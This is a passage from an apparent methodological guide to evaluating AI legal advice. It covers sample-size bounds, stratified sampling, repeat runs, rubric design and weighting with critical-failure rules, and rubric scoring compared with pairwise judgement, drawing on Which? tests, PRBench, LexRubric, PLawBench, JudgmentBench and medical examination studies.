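| 10% | 28% | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% | 37% | 5% |

Suppose an evaluator grades *n* cases and finds no dangerous advice. The same formula gives the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with this result. At that rate, *p*, an evaluator would find no dangerous advice in *n* cases only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

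Twelve cases without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of more than 20%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such cases. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would then need roughly 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

The rule works only if the cases are a random sample of the ones the evaluator wants to generalise to, and if the graders notice every failure. If graders catch only four in five dangerous answers, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. If someone chose the 300 cases because they were interesting, the rule gives no bound on the failure rate among ordinary users.

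Reading 300 files would also take up to 350 hours at the pace of a legal aid review. Most transcripts are shorter than a legal file, but few evaluators could pay experienced solicitors to read 300 of them for every new version of a system.

### Problem types and vulnerable clients

A purely random sample may contain almost nothing on the problems that matter most. Stratifying reduces this risk by dividing the cases into groups and drawing at random from each. The Legal Aid Agency does this in several areas of law. In immigration, for example, it groups cases into initial asylum claims, asylum appeals, asylum work with minors, and trafficking. The mix depends on how much of each the firm does.

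An evaluator of AI advice can group cases by problem type in the same way, but should include a larger share of vulnerable clients than there are among users. If they make up 4% of users, a random sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, which is too few to reliably find a dangerous fault that affects one in twenty. Suppose the evaluator instead tests 100 vulnerable clients and 200 others, and finds ten failures in the first group and four in the second. The raw failure rate is 14 out of 300, or 4.7%, which overstates the rate among all users because the sample contains so many vulnerable clients. Weighting each group by its real share of users gives 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 2%, or about 2.3%. The evaluator should publish both this overall rate and the 10% rate for vulnerable clients.

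How a client talks affects how well AI systems advise them, even when the facts are identical. In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues made each client cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. AI systems did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the adviser, and with withdrawn clients, who say little. Adversarial clients lowered performance much less, presumably because clients who argue still talk.

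One withdrawn client complained about an online post that accused a family of child abuse, and gave evasive answers about the child's photograph and any official investigation. Kimi-K2.6 treated the accusation as false and the child as identifiable, then recommended demanding an apology and damages. It scored zero for resolving the legal issues, a failure that a test with only cooperative clients would have missed.

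A client's vulnerability involves more than how they speak. They may be mentally ill, speak little English or share a phone with a violent partner. Evaluators should write the briefs for such clients with advisers who work with them.

### Asking the same question again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, and companies update them often, so a tenant may get different advice on Monday from what she would have got on Sunday. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, but they found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

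If a system gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the error. Five runs have a 33% chance of missing it and ten have an 11% chance. Each run should start in a new session, with no memory of earlier runs.

Repeats do not replace new cases, however. Suppose marks out of 100 vary between questions with a standard deviation of 15, and between runs of the same question with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error (the typical distance between the sample's average and the true one) is √(15²/*k* + 10²/*km*) for *k* questions asked *m* times each. Forty questions asked once have a standard error of 2.9 marks. Asking each five times reduces it only to 2.5, while asking 200 different questions once reduces it to 1.3 with the same amount of grading. For the same reason, 30 questions asked ten times do not count as 300 cases under the 3/*n* rule.

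An average score can also stay steady while the advice to individual clients varies. Zhang and colleagues ran every *LexPilot* test five times, and Claude Opus 5's score after questioning the client had a standard deviation of only 0.023. This suggests the ranking is stable, but individual clients could still have got different answers each time, with the changes in score cancelling out in the average. A reasonable compromise is to run most cases once, and to repeat a random subset and all the high-stakes cases at least five times.

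### What 40 consumer questions can support

A small set of questions can be enough to reveal errors in AI advice. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a test in which the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025. The questions covered four subjects: money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* explains that one question in each subject contained a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. When a researcher asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the limit for these tax-free savings was £20,000.

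Which? ran a smaller test in 2026, with 15 questions on personal finance. It used different questions and slightly different criteria, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

| AI tool | 2025 score (40 questions) | 2026 score (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
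| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

The 2025 test is good evidence that popular tools made serious mistakes on ordinary questions, because one clear example is enough to prove that. It is much weaker evidence of how often they made them. If a tool had given no dangerous answers to the 40 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still have been about 7%, and that figure assumes the questions were a random sample of what people ask, which they were not. If a quarter of the questions were legal, the corresponding figure for legal questions alone would be about 26%.

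The ranking is only partly reliable. If the marks for a tool's answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily produce a gap of eight or nine points between two equally good tools. The 16 points between Perplexity and Meta AI probably reflect a real difference, but the single-point gaps among the top four are too small to rank them. Perplexity went from first place to joint last in the second test, although the tools had also changed by then. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions in 2025, and Which? adjusted the score in proportion, which is fair only if the tool would have done equally well on the other 12.

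In the 2025 Which? test, each tool answered each question once, giving 228 answers in total, so the test could not measure variation between runs. The 2026 test included a simple version of a held-back fact. The researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, and revealed a £35,000 salary and a £10,000 deposit only if the tool asked. Three of the five tools asked about both, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only about the salary.

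Google rightly objected that scores from 15 queries were not representative. But Copilot and Google's own AI Overviews had also quoted out-of-date capital gains tax rates, and those answers would be wrong whatever the sample size. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results in OpenAI's own tests with search on. Which? could have checked that by repeating its 15 questions with search on and off.

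## Writing the criteria and combining them into a score

Which? had its experts mark every answer for the same five broad qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Most recent tests of AI legal advice use longer lists of specific criteria and add up the points. The choice of criteria and the rule for combining them can determine which of two systems scores higher, even if the graders agree on every verdict.

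### From a practitioner's list to a rubric

Suppose one of the test cases comes from a man in England who has fallen behind with his mortgage, his council tax and three credit cards. Most of his message is about the card companies, which phone him every evening. Near the end he mentions a letter about the house that says "hearing 14 May". He is more worried about the cards, but the hearing is more urgent, because a judge could order him to give up his home. The judge could also give him time to pay, especially if he turns up with a realistic offer.

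To build a rubric for this case, the evaluator can ask two or three debt advisers to list independently what a competent adviser would ask him or tell him. Items on every list are probably essential, but an item on only one list needs a good argument and may be a matter of taste. In *The Peer Review Process*, a 2019 guide to introducing peer review of legal aid work, Paterson suggests drawing criteria from professional standards or training manuals and showing them to as many specialist groups as possible. Sherr and Paterson also think it essential that reviewers help write the criteria after reading a range of files, because by then they know what a file can reveal.

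The next step is to turn each item into a statement that a second adviser could check. "Explains his options properly" is too vague, because two advisers may disagree about what "properly" means. "Names at least two ways of dealing with the card debts and gives a drawback of each" is better, but an answer could do the first half and not the second, so it should become two criteria. Akyürek and colleagues, who built PRBench to test legal and financial advice, required each criterion to cover one thing, to be either true or false of an answer, and to contain all the information the grader needs. For example, a criterion should be "mentions the hearing on 14 May" rather than "mentions the right hearing date", because a grader who has not read the man's message can't check the second.

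Splitting a topic into several criteria can give it too much weight in the score. If the budget has six small criteria and the hearing has one, the budget will dominate the score unless someone corrects for it. It is safer to decide first how many points each topic is worth, and then divide those points among its criteria.

The evaluator should then try the draft on real answers, including some bad ones. In Scotland, leading practitioners revised the first draft of the criminal criteria in early 2003, and another group of practitioners then worked in pairs to try it on case files. A similar test for AI advice might use a dozen answers from several systems. An experienced adviser would roughly rank them by quality before anyone applies the rubric. If the scores give a very different order, the rubric is probably missing something or giving too much weight to something minor. Paterson recommends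 checking after a pilot whether any wording confused the reviewers, and whether to amend, remove or add criteria.

The evaluator should freeze the rubric, with a version number and a date, before anyone grades the systems being compared. Someone who can still edit the criteria after reading the answers will be tempted to add whatever their favourite system did well.

### General criteria and criteria for one case

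The Legal Aid Agency's question "How legally correct was the advice given?" works for any civil case. Its main advantage is that an evaluator can use it on a real conversation that nobody planned for. But the grader has to supply all the knowledge. A grader who overlooks the hearing on 14 May might well give full marks to an answer that also overlooks it.

Criteria written for a single case record that knowledge so that a less experienced grader or a model can use it, but they cost much more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid legal experts about $154,000, or about $177 per question, to write reference answers and criteria for 872 questions in *LexRubric*, a test of Chinese legal advice. Such criteria also miss anything their writers did not think of, and they can't be reused for other cases.

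Criteria can also be written at a level in between, for a type of case. Sherr and Paterson reprint older British forms that do this. On the form for family cases, reviewers rated separately how comprehensive the advice was on divorce, children, money and injunctions. On the form for criminal cases, they judged whether advice to plead guilty came too early, too late or at the right time. Questions like these help graders remember what to look for, and nobody has to write a new rubric for every client.

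Sherr and Paterson found by trial and error that reviewers work best with about twenty criteria. A longer list leaves reviewers time for fewer files and makes their marks less consistent. A very short list may also make marks less consistent, presumably because each reviewer has to decide what a broad question covers. Paterson later put the maximum at about 30. The AI benchmarks are in the same range, with a median of 17 criteria for PRBench's law questions and an average of 19 in LexRubric. Reviewers' time matters less if a model does the grading, but a long list is still more likely to contain overlapping criteria and takes more work to keep up to date.

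For most evaluators, the best choice is probably to combine a few general criteria used for every case, ten or fifteen specific to the case, and an overall rating to cover anything those criteria miss.

### Criteria for people who are not lawyers

Much testing of legal AI is about work for lawyers and companies. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers commercial legal work, acknowledges that researchers still need to study what quality means in legal aid.

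Margaret Hagan, who runs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford, has made a start. Hagan, in *Measuring What Matters*, describes three pieces of research. In the first, 46 members of the public tried AI legal tools and said how useful and trustworthy they found them. In the second, 21 legal professionals ranked possible criteria by importance. In the third, legal experts assessed real AI answers. Her rubric has four criteria:

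- **Accuracy:** is the information correct, and does the answer put risky rights in context?
- **Actionability:** does the answer give steps that the person can take?
- **Empowerment:** does it help the person feel able to handle the problem?
- **Strategic caution:** does it avoid frightening the person unnecessarily or putting them off acting?

The condition about risky rights comes from cases like withholding rent. In many American states, a tenant may withhold rent if the landlord neglects repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure slightly wrong can face eviction. An answer that mentions the right without the risk is true but could still harm the tenant.

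Both the public and the professionals gave legal citations a low priority, but tests for lawyers often treat them as central. In a sample law rubric from PRBench, for example, naming a particular court decision earns the maximum 10 points. A lawyer drafting a motion needs that case, but the man with the mortgage mostly needs to know what to do before 14 May.

The experts found that the most harmful mistakes were procedural, such as a wrong deadline or the wrong court, which is a good reason to give dates a lot of weight. This finding also limits another of Hagan's conclusions, that a slightly less precise answer can be more useful if it tells people what to do. That is reasonable when an answer says the deadline is often seven days and tells the person to check their own, but not when it confidently gives the wrong deadline.

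Blanket advice to consult a lawyer can discourage people who can't afford one, so a rubric should not give points just for including a disclaimer. "Names a free service that the user can contact before the hearing" would be a better criterion. Hagan's four criteria are too broad to check as they stand, and nobody tracked what happened to the users, but they make good headings for more specific criteria. Clients are better placed than experts to judge empowerment.

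### PRBench

PRBench has 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law. The 182 professionals who wrote them drew on their own work and on clients' questions. All the lawyers had law degrees, and each finance expert had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. In 47% of the law tasks, the person asking is not an expert. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories.

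About 30% of the tasks are multi-turn conversations. The experts wrote the user's messages, other AI models wrote the earlier replies, and the rubric covers only the final answer, which the system under test writes. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether that system would have asked the right questions from the start.

Each task has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10. For each weight, the expert chose one of six levels and then a number within it. Akyürek and colleagues hoped this would make the weights more consistent.

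| Level | Weight |
|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 |
| Important | +4 to +7 |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that fits the description loses points. The score for an answer is

score = (sum of the weights of all the criteria it meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

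A very bad answer can score less than zero. A system's result is the average over all the tasks, or zero if that average is negative.

A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the drafting rules. Independent experts then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and agreed with 93.9% of them. At that rate, a task with 17 criteria has, on average, about one that another expert would reject.

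To test the grading, two experts and several models marked two systems' answers to 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts, and Akyürek and colleagues chose it as the grader because it was cheaper than the other models that did as well. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the two experts gave the same verdict 79.6% of the time, so they disagreed on about one verdict in five, although the criteria were supposed to be objective. Random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but the score for any one answer is much less certain.

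When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best systems scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the tasks, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Systems with similar totals could have very different strengths. In one group of criteria on corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

By early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale AI's law ranking with an average of 61% of the available points. This does not mean that 61% of its answers were safe to follow. Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 43%, while its much older GPT-5 Pro got 50%. The newer model may give worse legal advice, or it may give good advice that fits the rubrics less closely, perhaps because it leaves out secondary points. Experienced lawyers would have to read a sample of both models' answers to find out.

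### Two Chinese benchmarks

LexRubric follows PRBench's approach closely. PLawBench, another test of Chinese legal work, differs from it in ways that matter to anyone writing a rubric.

| | LexRubric | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 473 consultations and 176 exam-style questions | 60 consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 legal documents |
| Criteria | 12,337, each testing one thing | About 12,500, some with several parts |
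| What earns points in a consultation | Mainly what the answer tells the user | Asking for missing facts |
| Severely harmful advice | Negative points, up to 10 per criterion | A score of zero in consultations |
| Best score when published | 75% (Kimi K2.6) | 70% (GPT-5.2) |

Before writing criteria for LexRubric, the experts agreed on standards for eight recurring situations, including emergencies, missing information and uncertain law. They then wrote criteria for each question, some based on the shared standards and some on the facts. The standard on emergencies covers urgent legal steps, so it would apply to the hearing on 14 May.

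Chen and colleagues also tested each rubric on answers from three Qwen models of different sizes. If the larger models did not score higher, or the scores were too close together, the researchers looked for faults in the rubric and had legal experts confirm any fixes. They dropped questions that still did not separate the models, leaving 649. The test is inexpensive to run and finds vague criteria, but it favours questions on which larger models do better. It might remove a question that an evaluator of debt advice would want to keep, such as one where all three models overlook a court date.

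To check the grading, three experts scored six AI models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the model grader agreed with the experts on which model was better in 90% of model pairs. That supports the ranking, but the grader could still be wrong about many individual answers.

For *PLawBench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 39 legal experts write the questions and reference answers, at an average of three hours each. Unusually, the consultations test what the system asks. The user leaves out or hides important facts, and the system earns three points for asking about a decisive fact, two for an important one and one for a detail. But the instructions require at least 25 questions, while each case has only about nine facts to find, so a system can score well by asking about everything. A worried client would probably give up long before then, so an evaluator who copies the idea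 should limit the number of questions or deduct points for wasted ones.

In some of the case analyses, a system gets points for its reasoning only if it takes the steps in the right order. In a copyright case, for example, it has to decide whether an image is protected before deciding whether anyone copied it. This rule can expose an answer that reached the right conclusion by luck. But applying it too literally could penalise a sound answer that starts with the conclusion, as most clients would prefer.

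A model graded the answers here too, and its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.86 for consultations, 0.81 for case analyses and 0.72 for documents. The correlation for consultations was only 0.47 with GPT-5.1, another candidate grader, so the scores depend on the choice of grader as well as the rubric.

The two benchmarks rank GPT-5.2 very differently. It came first of 24 models on PLawBench, five points ahead of Qwen3-Max, but 14th of 18 on LexRubric, where it scored 56% and Qwen3-Max scored 74%. The benchmarks differ in their questions, instructions and graders as well as their rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the criteria. Still, both are meant to measure practical ability in the same country's law, and a buyer who had seen only one could easily have chosen the wrong model.

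### When the higher score is the worse advice

Here is a finished rubric for the man with the mortgage, with two invented answers. Nine criteria are worth 5 points each and the one about the hearing is worth 10, for a total of 55.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about his income and essential spending | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how much he owes on each debt | 5 | Yes | Yes |
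| Tells him to put the mortgage and council tax before the cards | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names at least two ways of dealing with the card debts | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives a drawback of each | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to stop the evening phone calls | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a benefits check | 5 | Yes | No |
| Warns him not to borrow more to pay his debts | 5 | Yes | No |
| Refers him to a free debt adviser | 5 | Yes | Yes |
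| Points out that the hearing on 14 May could cost him his home | 10 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **55** | **45 (82%)** | **35 (64%)** |

Answer A scores 18 percentage points higher than Answer B, although a man who follows Answer A may miss the hearing and lose his house. Answer B covers less, but it gives him a chance to keep the house, and he can ask about benefits later. Most debt advisers would surely prefer B.

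The evaluator could give the hearing more weight. A leads by four ordinary criteria, or 20 points, so B only ties when the hearing is worth 20. Negative points have a similar effect. Taking 10 points off any answer that omits the hearing brings A down to 35 points, the same as B. Under a critical-failure rule, an answer that omits the hearing fails, whatever its total.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better score |
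|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing worth 10 | 82% | 64% | A |
| Hearing worth 20 | 69% | 69% | Tie |
| Hearing worth 30 | 60% | 73% | B |
| Hearing worth 10, with 10 off for missing it | 64% | 64% | Tie |
| Critical failure for missing the hearing | Fail | 64% | B |

A weight of 30 works for these two answers but not for every pair. If B had met only one of the ordinary criteria, it would have scored 35 points to A's 45. The hearing has to weigh more than 45, the total for everything else, to guarantee that no answer can make up for missing it. But with a weight of 50, every answer that mentioned the hearing would score between 53% and 100%, so the score would be a poor measure of the rest of the advice. The critical-failure rule protects the client without compressing the range of the other scores.

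Negative points are more useful for harmful statements than for omissions, which already lose the points for the missing item. Suppose a third answer meets all ten criteria but also tells him he needn't go to the hearing because the court will write to him afterwards. With a 10-point penalty, it scores 45 out of 55, the same as A and well ahead of B, so this mistake should also count as a critical failure.

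PRBench also penalizes severe errors too lightly. Its scale describes a critically detrimental error as one that makes an answer "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical". But the positive weights in its sample law rubric add up to roughly 150, so even the maximum penalty would remove only about 7% of the available points.

Under Shi and colleagues' critical-failure rule, a system gets zero for a consultation if, for example, it helps the user fake evidence. The rule covers harmful guidance but not dangerous omissions, so a system loses only three points for failing to ask about a decisive fact. Averaging also hides the zeros. A system that scores 80% on 95 answers and zero on five averages 76%, the same as a system that scores 76% on all 100 and never does anything dangerous. Evaluators should publish the rate of critical failures next to the average, for much the same reason that the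 Legal Aid Agency refuses to average a firm's files.

Under a critical-failure rule, a single wrong verdict can fail a good answer. If a grader wrongly finds a failure 5% of the time on each critical criterion, and the mistakes are independent, a faultless answer will fail 5% of the time with one such criterion, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Two or three critical criteria per case are usually enough, and a second grader should check every failure. Someone should also recheck a sample of the passes, because missing a real failure does more harm than reporting a false one.

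### How rubrics go wrong

Long answers have an advantage under most rubrics, because every extra topic is another chance to score and padding loses no points. In PRBench, three models wrote nearly twice as much as the top scorers but scored lower, and in finance Kimi K2 Thinking matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. These comparisons don't settle whether the rubrics reward length, because the models differ in too many other ways. A better test is to add a paragraph of generic tips to answer A, including "check your post for any court dates". If its score goes up by 10 points, the criterion on the hearing is too loose.

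Overlapping criteria count the same point several times. PRBench's drafting rules forbid overlap, but the sample law rubric, about a man facing prosecution for recording a police officer from his driveway, still contains it. At least four criteria test, in slightly different words, whether the answer says the officer could not expect privacy. An answer that leaves out this one argument loses more than 30 points. The independent experts may not have noticed, because they judged the criteria one at a time and each of these is reasonable by itself. Overlap shows up in the results as pairs of criteria that answers nearly always meet or miss together.

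A change in the law, such as the new threshold for rent arrears in May 2026, can make a good criterion wrong overnight. A criterion may be out of date if newer systems, or those with web search, start to fail it when older ones passed. But the grader can't assume that the system is right. Shi and colleagues analysed the mistakes of six models and found that five had cited old or repealed law. Every criterion that states a legal rule should therefore give its source and the date it was last checked.

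Rubric authors also fail to foresee some good answers. Suppose an answer tells the man to ask for the free duty adviser when he gets to court. This may be the most useful advice he could get, but a strict grader might decide that it doesn't meet a criterion about referring him to a free *debt* adviser. Chen and colleagues tell their grader to reject a match that takes several steps of inference. This prevents generous marking but makes it more likely that good answers will be rejected. PRBench's sample law rubric appears to deduct points for mentioning other pretrial defences that some lawyers might want to consider, such as asking the court to exclude evidence. Evaluators usually notice the problem when an answer scores low but an experienced adviser rates it highly. If the adviser is right, the evaluator should widen the criterion, issue a new version of the rubric and mark every system's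 answers again, so that the change doesn't benefit only one system.

Finally, graders' standards can shift as they read. After twenty poor answers, a mediocre one may look good. In a nine-month Scottish pilot, two reviewers trained on the same criteria, but one failed considerably more files than the other, either because their standards drifted or because they differed from the start. Sherr and Paterson report that the two treated missing information differently and that one used a higher pass mark; the criteria had not settled either point. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for this than a scale from 1 to 5, but graders can still come to apply words such as "explains" or "warns" more strictly or loosely over time. An evaluator can check for this by mixing a few answers from the first week in with later ones. If the graders now mark them consistently higher or lower than before, their standard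 has shifted, and the answers in between need marking again.

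## Scoring against criteria or comparing answers side by side

A strict grader and a lenient one can give the same answer very different marks, and either may mark it differently a month later. Asking graders which of two answers is better avoids much of this inconsistency, because one who would fail both and one who would pass both can still agree on which is better. But a comparison leaves out information that a score would record, so the choice between the two methods depends on what the grade is for.

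### Three judgements of the same advice

Of the three answers to the man with mortgage arrears, Answer A leaves out the court hearing, Answer B covers less but warns him about it, and Answer C tells him he doesn't need to go. A and C each scored 82% on the rubric, and B scored 64%. A debt adviser giving an overall rating would probably fail A and C and might give B a bare pass. If she only had to choose between A and B, she would pick B without having to decide whether it was good enough.

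Scoring each criterion separately shows a developer what each answer left out, but the total depends on how the criteria are weighted. An overall rating lets the adviser grading the answer decide how much each criterion matters in that case, but another adviser may set a different standard for a pass. In comparative judgement, evaluators repeatedly choose the better of two answers, and their choices are combined into a ranking. They don't need to agree on a pass mark, but the ranking alone doesn't show which answers are good enough.

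### From choices to a scale

Suppose 15 debt advisers compare every pair. Ten prefer B to A, ten prefer A to C, and twelve prefer B to C. Evaluators usually turn choices like these into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a strength, θ, and the chance that a grader prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Only the differences between strengths affect that likelihood, so evaluators have to fix the scale by convention, for example by making the strengths add up to zero.

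| Answer | Comparisons won, out of 30 | θ | exp(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 22 | +0.69 | 2 |
| A | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | −0.69 | 0.5 |

The formula gives B a chance of 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, against A, and 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80%, against C. These match the advisers' choices exactly, though an exact fit is rare with real data.

The model also reduces the number of comparisons needed. If nobody had compared B with C, the evaluator could have estimated the result from the other two pairs. The odds are two to one for B over A and two to one for A over C, so they are four to one for B over C, which is the same 80%. Ten systems make 45 possible pairs, and an evaluator can skip many of them.

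This works only if the answers fit on a single scale. If most advisers preferred B to A, A to C, and C to B, no set of strengths could reproduce their choices. The scale also looks more exact than it is when it is based on few choices. If A and B were equally good, 15 advisers would still split at least ten to five in B's favour about 15% of the time.

### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (May 2026), by researchers at Stanford and two companies, tested rubric scoring and side-by-side comparison on the same legal work. It used 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger and finding the weaknesses in a motion. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts.

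The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer every task at three levels of quality. They told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched method from one task to the next. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

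| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the answer from the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and random orders would average 0. Comparisons did almost perfectly, and the rubrics did little better than chance. The gap in the second row is much smaller because the researchers calculated the rank correlation after pooling all the lawyers who had judged a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 67% chance of picking the better answer, the majority will pick it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. An evaluator with only one lawyer per pair should therefore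 expect accuracy of about 67%.

Adding graders helps less if the rubric rewards the wrong things, because their average score becomes more stable but still reflects whatever the rubric measures.

The time saving also shrinks as the number of systems grows. Three answers make three pairs, but six make 15. At the median times, comparing all 15 pairs would take about 29 minutes, and scoring the six answers once each would take about 28. With more than six systems, comparisons are quicker only if the evaluator skips some pairs.

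The researchers also gave both jobs to eight AI models, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. These are the results for five of them, with the lawyers for reference:

| Grader | Higher level won, comparisons | Higher level won, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
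| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A program that always chose the answer with more words would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so matching that order does not show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

### Longer answers or better ones?

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. To test how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers compare 300 of their original pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one, at its original quality setting, to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. The rate at which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

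The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a remainder, *Q*. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it:

before: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%
after: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *L* = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 for *Q*. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%. The length effect may not all be bias, since the longer rewrite may have contained more useful analysis.

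The model implies that the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57% of the time if the two answers had been equally long. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

The lawyers may have relied on length because they were hurrying. In half the pairs, one answer was longer by about 600 words or more. Reading those extra words alone would take over two minutes at an ordinary speed, but the median comparison took less than that. Each lawyer saw the same answer in two pairs, which saved some reading, but many were probably skimming.

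A more basic problem is that the intended order may not match the quality of the advice. The researchers varied quality by asking for more or less depth and nuance, and did not plant legal errors. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and thought the differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers. But nobody established that the excellent answers gave more accurate advice, and they may have contained more mistakes. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the average points earned rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 10.3 for excellent ones, but the deductions for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0. If those deductions were fair, there was good reason not to rank the excellent answers first. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer only 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those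 with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, but they may have been less impressed by depth for its own sake.

Individual rubric criteria often failed to separate answers from different levels. When the researchers compared such answers on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, two answers might both mention the right clause and tie, even though one explained it better. But the study tested only the rubrics that Harvey supplied, some of which had as few as two or three criteria. A rubric that covered reasoning more closely might have done better.

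So an evaluator who wants to know which of several systems experts prefer can reasonably use comparisons, with several experts per pair and the same word limit for every system. Nothing in the study suggests that comparisons would expose an answer that omits a court date. An evaluator could test this by copying 20 good answers and replacing one vital sentence in each copy with a harmless one of the same length. One group of advisers would score the originals and the damaged copies against a rubric, and another would compare them in pairs. The better method for advice work is the one that more often ranks the original above its damaged copy.

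### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

JudgmentBench leaves out the overall rating. Medical schools have studied it for decades because they need to decide whether a trainee can operate safely or examine a patient properly. In their examinations, the trainee moves between stations, each with a different task, while an examiner watches. The examiner ticks off steps on a checklist, gives an overall rating on a scale, or does both.

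Regehr and colleagues (1998) had 53 trainee surgeons perform operations on models at eight stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, and the other gave only an overall rating. The researchers measured how consistently trainees scored from station to station, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for overall ratings given without a checklist, and 0.89 for overall ratings given after one.

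The overall ratings were also more valid. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in trainees' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first did not significantly improve how well the overall rating predicted a trainee's level.

Later reviews that pooled simulation studies, mostly of surgery and other hands-on skills, were less favourable to overall ratings on agreement between examiners, which was about the same for checklists (0.81) and overall ratings (0.78). Overall ratings were still more consistent from station to station (0.80 against 0.69), though the margins of error overlap. The two kinds of score correlate at 0.76, so trainees who do well on one usually, but not always, do well on the other.

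The checklist's lower reliability across stations matters to anyone who can use only a few test cases. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, an examination with a reliability of 0.69 needs about 1.8 times as many stations to reach 0.80. If the same held for advice, an evaluator using only a checklist would need 18 cases to match the consistency of overall ratings on ten.

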